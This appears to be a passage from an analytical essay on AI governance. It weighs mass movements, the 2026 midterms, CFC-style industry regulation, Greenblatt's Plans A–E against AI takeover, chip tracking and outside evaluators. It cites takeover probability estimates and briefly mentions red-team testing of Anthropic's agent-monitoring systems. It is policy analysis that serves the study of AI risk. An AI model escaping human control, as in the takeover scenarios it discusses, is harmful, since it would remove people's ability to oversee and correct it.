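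The size of a crowd is also partly a result of wider support. A movement that gets one person in thirty onto the streets usually has the sympathy of many more who stay at home. Organisers who reached the same number by spending heavily on coaches and advertising might not have that sympathy.

In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people. The "No Kings" protests against President Trump in October 2025, among the largest in the country's history, drew between five and seven million by most estimates. A protest of 12 million people would be about 60,000 times the size of the San Francisco protest, and the protesters would still be unable to vote in China or any other foreign country that builds advanced AI.

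### Public concern and salience

Large majorities in Britain and America say they want rules for AI. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites polls in which 89% of Britons wanted an independent regulator with real powers, and 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

But people can favour a rule without caring much about it. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, the policy writer Anton Leicht objected in February 2025 that safety regulation polled well but was absent when people ranked the issues they cared about. That was still mostly true just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that when the *New York Times* and Siena asked people which issue mattered most to their vote, 22% named the economy and fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos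 poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem.

An NBC exit poll seems to contradict this. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in the poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The results probably differ because NBC named the subject and asked people to rate it, whereas the *Times* left them to think of one themselves. The *Times*'s lower figure is better for estimating how many people would switch sides over AI, and NBC's is better for estimating how many would welcome a candidate's promise to regulate it.

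Most of those people do not share the main worries of AI safety groups. Transformer reports that in a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic, extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. ControlAI has tried to change this by paying popular video creators. One paid video drew 1.6 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), about 200 times as many as all the videos on ControlAI's own channel had received in 2025 and 2026. The views show that people will watch a video about the danger, but they don't show that people will vote because of it.

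Politicians took up AI in their campaigns. Hashim and colleagues found that in almost half of the key battleground races, the messages that House Democrats' campaign committee posted for its allies mentioned AI and data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a count of more than 130 federal and governors' races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction, but tax breaks for data centres were a much more common target. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects victory speeches that continued the theme. Sherrod Brown, newly elected to the Senate from Ohio, told supporters, "I do not work for data centers."

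### The 2026 elections as a test

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections, $27.9 million of it on the industry's side and $44.4 million on the side of stricter rules. Gage sorts the main groups by what they want:

| Group | Aim | Main backers | Record in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One federal law that overrides state AI rules | Venture capitalists and OpenAI's president | Lost three competitive races, won one and several safe seats |
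| Public First | Binding rules for the most advanced AI | Anthropic, which gave $40 million | All four Democrats listed won, as did one of five Republicans |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Make AI-industry money a liability for candidates | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All 11 of their targets lost |

Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from the national swing to the Democrats, even though these records look like a triumph for regulation. Outside the safe seats, Leading the Future and Public First backed 13 of the candidates Gage names. A prediction that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of them. In one Florida district the two groups backed opposing candidates, and the industry group's Democrat beat the safety group's Republican.

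The 11 defeated targets were ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted. The swing to the Democrats can explain the defeats of the nine Republicans, but not that of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California. Earlier research also gives reason to doubt that the money had much effect on the results. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, almost no effect on whom people voted for in general elections.

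The money may have mattered more as a threat. Industry groups had hoped to make politicians afraid of supporting regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October they were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, as reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) predicts that members of Congress will be less frightened of industry money from now on. Members only need to believe that the money failed for this to happen.

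Local votes on data centres are better evidence of what the public wants, because each was about a single issue. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger at AI with helping Democrats in key races, whereas Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside the local measures and some local contests. Either way, the measures could slow AI somewhat. Hashim quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. However, the bans do nothing to make models safer, and companies can build some of that capacity elsewhere.

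### From an election to a law

Hashim expects the new Congress, which meets on 3 January 2027, to pass a law within months that requires testing and official approval of the most powerful models. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, predicts that AI will top the agenda and that committees will use hearings and subpoenas to ask about topics including how companies test their models before release. But hearings can't create the legal requirements Hashim expects, and Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) notes that Congress has trouble enforcing its subpoenas.

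Some of the attention will also go to other matters. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) contains a running list of the investigations lawmakers have promised. As of late November, the latest entry concerned possible corruption in the government's dealings with the chipmaker Nvidia.

President Trump can veto any bill. On Hashim's highest estimate, Democrats will have 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate in the Senate, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Hashim thinks the defeat may make Trump more willing to sign. But Trump has already issued an order on AI regulation that Schneier, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, describes as a challenge to the will of voters in both Democratic and Republican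 states.

Leicht argues in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that the window for AI laws opens after the midterms and closes when the next primaries begin, which leaves only about a year.

Public pressure has already blocked a law. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI rules from a larger bill. Leicht believes they did so because they thought the opposition was widespread and genuine. But blocking a bill is easier than passing one, because 41 of the 100 senators can stop most bills, whereas a new law needs both chambers and usually the president.

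The nuclear freeze campaign got much further than the AI movement has, but it still did not get the law it wanted. It began in 1980 and asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop making nuclear weapons together. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that November voters in eight of nine states backed the idea. The House of Representatives passed only a non-binding resolution, and in 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states. Reagan did sign a treaty in 1987 to destroy one class of missiles, and some historians give the movement part of the credit. Other movements have needed even longer. British campaigners founded their committee against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade 20 years later.

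The last link, from law to developers' conduct, depends on the fewest people, because a law on the most advanced models binds only a handful of companies. Some state AI laws already work this way. Legal requirements can also end quickly. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on their most powerful models, and President Trump cancelled it 15 months later.

### Would a popular movement backfire?

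Some campaigners think a lack of political will is the main obstacle to AI safety. They say developers already know of many useful precautions but don't take them because competition leaves no time or money for them. On this view, further research will achieve little until governments force developers to act. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if developers carry on roughly as they are, and 19% under a strong international agreement. These are personal judgements, but even a much smaller difference would justify a great deal of campaigning.

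Even if all this is true, millions of people may not have to join in. A few hundred officials and politicians make most of the decisions, and briefing them is quicker than building a movement. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post by a veteran campaigner, warns that pitting the public and experts against companies and governments is slow at best, and that there is probably no time for it.

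Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, favours involving the public. Its 2025 report on AI, quoted by Transformer, found that most advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". The group argues that movements suit a technology that changes fast and affects many parts of life. Cathy Rogers, a co-author, says that climate groups use very different tactics but share the goal of slowing and reversing warming. Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centres and researchers who fear superintelligence have no such common goal.

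The group's own essay in Waging Nonviolence (2025) concedes that AI protests are still scattered and local. It also presents San Francisco's ban on facial recognition as a success story and attributes it to anger over the wrongful arrest of a man named Williams, but the city passed the ban in May 2019, eight months before the arrest.

Leicht makes the fullest case against a mass movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. One of Leicht's arguments is that useful AI policies keep changing, while movements hold on to their demands. A movement that had formed around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, would now be asking for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can measure reductions in extinction risk. One way around the problem is to demand an agency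 that can update its own tests, so that the rules can change without the movement having to change its demand.

Leicht also expects causes with more public support to take over the movement. The election results support this, since the clearest victories were about data centres. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First replies, in Transformer, that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the groups that organise voters will decide what the law contains. Extinction is already last on the public's list of fears, so people who worry about it may need allies to get it into a bill. This is a good argument for joining a coalition, but only if somebody who cares about extinction is present when staffers write the text.

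Leicht also worries that organised support looks fake. Politicians take public anger seriously when it seems spontaneous, and opponents can dismiss it once they find a wealthy donor behind it. Anthropic's $40 million now gives them an obvious target. Still, 40 local votes would be hard to dismiss that way, and the candidates who campaigned on AI evidently did not think the anger was fake.

Finally, Leicht fears that the public will blame moderate groups for what extremists do. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Radicals can also help a cause. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads, was unpopular, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then benefited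 from this attention. Leicht accepts that moderates can gain when the public sees them as clearly separate from radicals, but thinks AI safety groups share too many funders to be seen that way.

Leicht would rather see small groups that each represent particular people, such as young people, artists or workers, on particular issues. This would avoid some of the blame and capture, but it would also make it harder to assemble the votes for a major law. Leicht has underestimated the politics of AI before. In early 2025, Leicht saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026. The party did campaign on AI, though more on electricity bills than on safety.

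### What a sudden shock changes

A disaster can get a stalled bill passed within months. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to tighten American drug regulation since 1959, and by mid-1962 his bill was close to failure. That July, newspapers reported that a sleeping pill called thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress then unanimously passed a stronger version of the bill, which became law in October.

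A shocking event doesn't always change the law. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. Four months later the Senate rejected a bill to expand them. An organised minority cared more about defeating the bill than the majority cared about passing it.

A rough calculation suggests that preparing a bill in advance improves the chance of passing it before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away, Congress would take longer than that to pass a law without a major AI accident, and such an accident has a 15% chance of happening in any given year. If campaigners already have a draft bill and sponsors, so that Congress can act within a year of an accident, the accident has to happen in the first four years, which has a 48% chance. If they start only after the accident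 and the law takes three years, the accident has to happen in the first two, which has a 28% chance.

Both figures are too high if the first serious accident might be the catastrophe itself. Leicht argued in the 2025 essay on safety policy that AI could go well right up until it goes very badly, so there may be no useful warning. The type of shock also matters. After an AI-assisted attack on hospitals, politicians would probably demand better defences against hackers, and they might not pass a bill to keep AI systems under human control until a different accident occurred.

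## Do plans that work through a few developers avoid the problem?

A campaign for an AI law may need millions of supporters, but only a handful of companies have to obey the law once it exists. Plans that work through a few developers try to change what those companies do without waiting for society to change. If a company trains its model to refuse to help with biological weapons, every customer has the safer model on the day it is released, without having to install a patch or learn a habit. Such a plan takes time mostly because someone has to get the company, or a government with power over it, to act.

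### The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

The best historical model is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in fridges, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Billions of people used products that contained CFCs, but few companies made them. The United States had five producers, and the largest, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world market.

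Governments agreed on 16 September 1987 to limit the chemicals, and their treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, according to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*. The treaty restricts supply instead of banning use outright, as ACS GCIPR's guide for chemists, also titled *Montreal Protocol*, explains. Households could keep their old fridges, and shops sold replacements with a different coolant.

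At first the treaty required only a 50% cut in CFC production. NOAA, the US agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere, says governments tightened it as the evidence grew stronger and substitutes became available. Revisions in 1990 and 1992 turned the 50% cut, due by 1998, into a complete phase-out in rich countries by the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances* summarises a US rule of 30 July 1992 that limited production and consumption. The treaty came 13 years after the warning, and almost all production in rich countries ended little more than eight years after the treaty.

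DuPont had looked for CFC substitutes in the 1970s but shelved the work around 1980, because they would have cost more and customers had no reason to switch. Limits on every producer's CFCs would give customers a reason. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont helped bring about the treaty out of economic self-interest. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and the substitutes promised better margins to DuPont and a few other producers. The discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of a law that applied only in the United States added pressure.

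An AI developer that stops training more powerful models gives up its next product and has no substitute to sell. A rule that requires expensive safety tests might still suit companies that already run them, since it would raise their rivals' costs.

Even the CFC phase-out required many organisations to change. Falkner (2005) points out that the industries that used CFCs, as well as the chemical companies, affected its speed. Makers of fridges and electronics had to redesign their products or production lines before governments could safely tighten the limits.

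Some producers broke the ban on the chemical CFC-11. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions had been rising since 2012, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards. Scientists detected this cheating by sampling the air, but a secret training run releases nothing that distant stations could measure. Ozone loss also depends on the total amount released, so a factory that makes 1% of the old total does roughly 1% of the damage. But if a single developer's AI system escaped human control, it might hardly matter how many other developers had followed the rules.

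### Trading political will for time

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans against AI takeover by how much political will they need. Each plan requires less from governments and companies than the one before it, and leaves less time for safety work.

| Plan | Who must act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
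| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, by using up its lead over rivals | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company with little interest in the problem | Very little, with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

The people carrying out Plans C and D could start tomorrow, but they would have to work very quickly. Plan C ends in a handoff to AI systems, and people would have had only months to find out whether they can trust those systems.

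Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are loose judgements. Elsewhere, Greenblatt has given 19% for a strong international agreement, nearly three times the Plan A figure.

Although Plan A looks far safer, Greenblatt would put most effort into Plans C and D, and so into the staff and leaders of AI companies. The reasoning weights each reduction in risk by how likely that plan's situation is. Suppose Plan D has a 50% chance of happening, and some research would lower the risk there by five percentage points. That research lowers the overall risk by 2.5 points. If Plan A has a 10% chance, research that lowers the risk there by ten points lowers the overall risk by only one point.

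Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* uses the same letters with slightly different definitions. Marsh also considers Plans C and D the most likely and Plan A the least, but concludes that US policy over the next two or three years should try to make Plans A and B more likely. The two disagree more about what their readers can change than about the danger. An engineer at an AI company can improve Plan D this year, whereas an official might be able to start the register of AI chips that Plan A would need.

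### How Plan A would work

The most detailed version of Plan A is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and four co-authors published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the project, sets out the main steps:

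1. After an American presidential election dominated by AI in 2028, the new president proposes joint regulation to China, and China accepts.
2. The two governments tell the few companies that design or manufacture AI chips, such as Nvidia, Huawei and TSMC, to supply only licensed customers.
3. Inspectors trace the chips that already exist. The plan estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
4. The chips go into licensed data centres, which each side lets the other audit.
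5. From the early 2030s both countries raise the permitted level of AI ability together.
6. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. They keep these AIs in sealed data centres and use them to work on alignment.
7. In about 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, superintelligence follows.

The plan aims to finish within a decade or two because it assumes the agreement will weaken. Alexander's examples are the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the treaties limiting American and Russian warheads, which lasted decades but expired in 2026. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might also catch up after a decade or more. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous models will eventually need so little hardware that nobody can police it.

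If the plan worked, it would also help many of the slow plans. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence "gives society more time to prepare". The slow security practice imagined earlier would reach 8% of organisations by a deadline five years away, but 88% if the deadline were ten years later.

The timetable is tight, though. Equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. If engineers started only after a deal in 2029, they would finish in 2030 or 2031, but in the story superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal. Governments would have to pay for the equipment before agreeing to use it, or switch off training centres while they waited for it.

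### Can inspectors find the chips?

Past smuggling gives some reason to doubt the 98.5%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Plan A's inspectors would trace existing chips partly through manufacturers' customer records, which are unlikely to show where smuggled chips ended up.

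But old chips matter less each year. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 660,000 would be about 0.3% of that. Most chips also sit in huge data centres that are hard to hide. A cheat could try to train a model without data centres, but according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another of Alexander's posts, the largest successful training run spread over many locations has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models. By Plan A's estimate, training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

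A better algorithm could do more damage to the plan than hidden chips. Plan A requires developers to publish their research so that outsiders can check it. Under AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter predicts that researchers will find and publish a method that needs only modest hardware, and wants legal limits on sharing such discoveries. Another asks how that would help, since the American and Chinese governments would both know the method and could each run it in secret. The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress, but nobody knows whether such a discovery is possible, so a funder can't assume that controlling chips will provide the full ten years.

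*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter deal, also led by the United States and China. It would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe AI. It would also track chips, so it would have the same problems.

### Two governments and everyone behind them

Plan A needs only two governments to make the central decision, but each has to keep enough support at home to carry it out for a decade. The scenario assumes that America makes only good choices, while other countries act as they plausibly would. It therefore doesn't test whether voters would elect a president who would make those choices, or whether Congress would keep paying for inspections after the next election. Marsh expects AI companies to be extremely powerful by then and to lobby hard against unplugging chips.

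Voters in third countries could also object. The plan would put some data centres abroad, including Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's new chips without starting a war. One reader quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, could not imagine Canadians agreeing to that. In the middle years, the plan also relies on voters, politicians and journalists using AI forecasters to make wiser decisions, so it includes a society-wide step even though it is a plan for a few actors.

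*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds that the agreement describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's computing power, but gives no procedure for settling disagreements before then. In one scene, American regulators want to ban a Chinese discovery, and the two presidents yell at each other until Xi Jinping gives way. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but the only sign of a dangerous advance in AI might be an argument among experts. Either country could therefore fear that the other would destroy its computing power for some unrelated reason.

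The critique also gives reasons to doubt that China would want the deal. The United States leads in AI models by perhaps eight months, but China leads in electricity, batteries, robots and much else, and may not expect to lose. One of Plan A's authors replied that whichever country is behind will have more reason to agree, and that even a loose arrangement with full transparency would be better than none. Greenblatt likewise thinks the plan would still help if governments carried it out only partly or badly.

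The authors estimate a 5–20% chance that anything like Plan A will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### How fast have developers adopted safety practices?

Developers have already made many smaller changes, which give some evidence of how quickly they can change. The most common is publishing a safety framework, in which a company says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. By March 2025, about a dozen companies had done so.

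| Practice | First proposal or example | In effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks at about a dozen companies | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| California's law, SB 53 | February 2024, as an earlier bill | January 2026 | 23 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | September 2026 | October 2026 | About a month |
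| Outside evaluators inside OpenAI | September 2026 | November 2026 | About two months |

All of these took far less time than seat belts. The laws took longer than the companies' own decisions, and California's law requires less than its sponsors first wanted. The governor vetoed the earlier bill in 2024, and the version that passed mainly requires developers to publish frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require incident reports within 72 hours from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first state law to require annual independent audits. The governor of Illinois signed it in July 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028.

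### Adopting a practice and following it

Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety report on the model, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its Seoul promise. xAI said it would finish its framework by May 2025, but it released a new leading model in July before publishing the framework in August.

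Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026, partly because it thought a pause would achieve little while other developers continued.

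California's law makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, which is an improvement on a promise. But the developer still writes the framework, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation, equal to about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

Outside evaluators can check what companies do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR lists a separate exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR (2026) also reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and expected the company to revise the published text as a result.

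Anthropic went further in the autumn. It committed to stronger outside assessment in September, and on 15 October its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had access like that of employees. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six evaluators work in the company's offices and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But it can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

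OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR has too few staff and its people have close social ties to the companies they assess. METR acknowledges such ties and shares a building with some AI company staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors represent a government that can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

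METR's November report on Anthropic supports both sides. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose how much the company had redacted. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but it means competition limits what even a very open company will let outsiders publish.

The White House tried to extend outside checks to the whole industry on 29 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that company leaders accepted independent audits and that President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the pact creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*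 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies evidently adopt outside evaluation quickly when it leaves them free to carry on, but we can infer little from this about how they would respond to a rule that made them stop.

### If one developer refuses

A small number of actors makes each refusal more costly. Imagine a rule that five developers must follow, such as a ban on letting AI systems redesign themselves without human review. If each developer has an independent 80% chance of complying, all five comply only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Other assumptions give very different answers:

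| Version of the example | Result |
|---|---|
| All five must comply, each independently | 33% chance of success |
| All five must comply, and they always act alike | 80% chance of success |
| Any four of the five are enough | 74% chance of success |
| Each developer that complies removes a fifth of the risk | 80% of the risk removed on average |
| Ten developers must all comply, each independently | 11% chance of success |

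Enforcement is one reason developers might act alike. Suppose a government has a two-in-three chance of enforcing the rule, and each developer is 95% likely to comply with enforcement and 50% likely without it. Each developer's overall chance of complying is still 80%, but the chance that all five comply rises to 53%. If the government were certain to enforce the rule, the chance that all five comply would be 77%.

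Conditional promises can have the opposite effect. If all five developers drop the rule as soon as one refuses, the plan removes an average of only 33% of the risk, instead of 80%. OpenAI's clause about rivals is less extreme but tends towards the same effect.

The developers also have to keep following the rule. If each developer has a 99% chance of complying in any given year, independent of the others and of earlier years, the chance that all five comply for ten years is 61%. At 95% a year, it is 8%.

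Competition gives every developer a reason to refuse even when others agree. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China in AI. By September, the company was calling for developers to slow down the most advanced work. These positions can be consistent if American companies slow down only as much as their lead allows, but that limits a pause without China to months. Open-weight models trail the leading models by two to seven months, so a much longer pause would let developers outside the agreement catch up.

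Competition law makes it harder for companies to agree on a pause among themselves. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. American law forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell, but similar public statements alone are rarely enough to prove an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

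Even if the suit fails, it may discourage companies from talking to each other. It is less of a threat to plans in which each company tests its own models independently or a government orders all of them to stop. CFC makers worked within similar limits. More than a dozen shared the cost of testing whether their substitutes were toxic, but governments decided how much CFC each country could produce.

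### Legitimacy and concentrated power

The control that lets a company stop its model from helping to make a biological weapon, which few people would object to, also lets it decide what a billion users can ask about politics or medicine, and none of those users elected it. An agreement between developers and a president could also protect existing companies from new competitors. But a small group is easier to hold to account than a whole society, since a congressional committee can summon five chief executives by name. Marsh proposes a joint committee on advanced AI with the power to summon chief executives and examine confidential information.

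Marsh is more worried about Plan B. A government that is racing with China could say that national security requires it to keep the best models, and information about them, to itself. A few officials could then gain enormous power. Plan A is meant to avoid this by requiring developers to publish their research and by letting several companies in several countries reach the same level.

Plan A creates a different danger, because governments could read most of what people ask AI systems. According to the critique of the plan, it would limit how much computing power can run without keeping records of users' requests. Out of roughly 100 billion H100-equivalents, 100,000 would come with a firm promise not to keep records and another 100 million with a partial one. About 99.9% would have no such promise, and people would be using AI for nearly everything.

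The author who replied said that Plan A would still work with far more private use, and argued that surveillance could be even worse under Plans B, C and D. But a reader pointed out that any government able to carry out the private version could also carry it out without privacy, and would gain power by doing so. Voters might prevent that if they understood the difference and made it an election issue, but many would have to start caring about data-retention rules within a few years.
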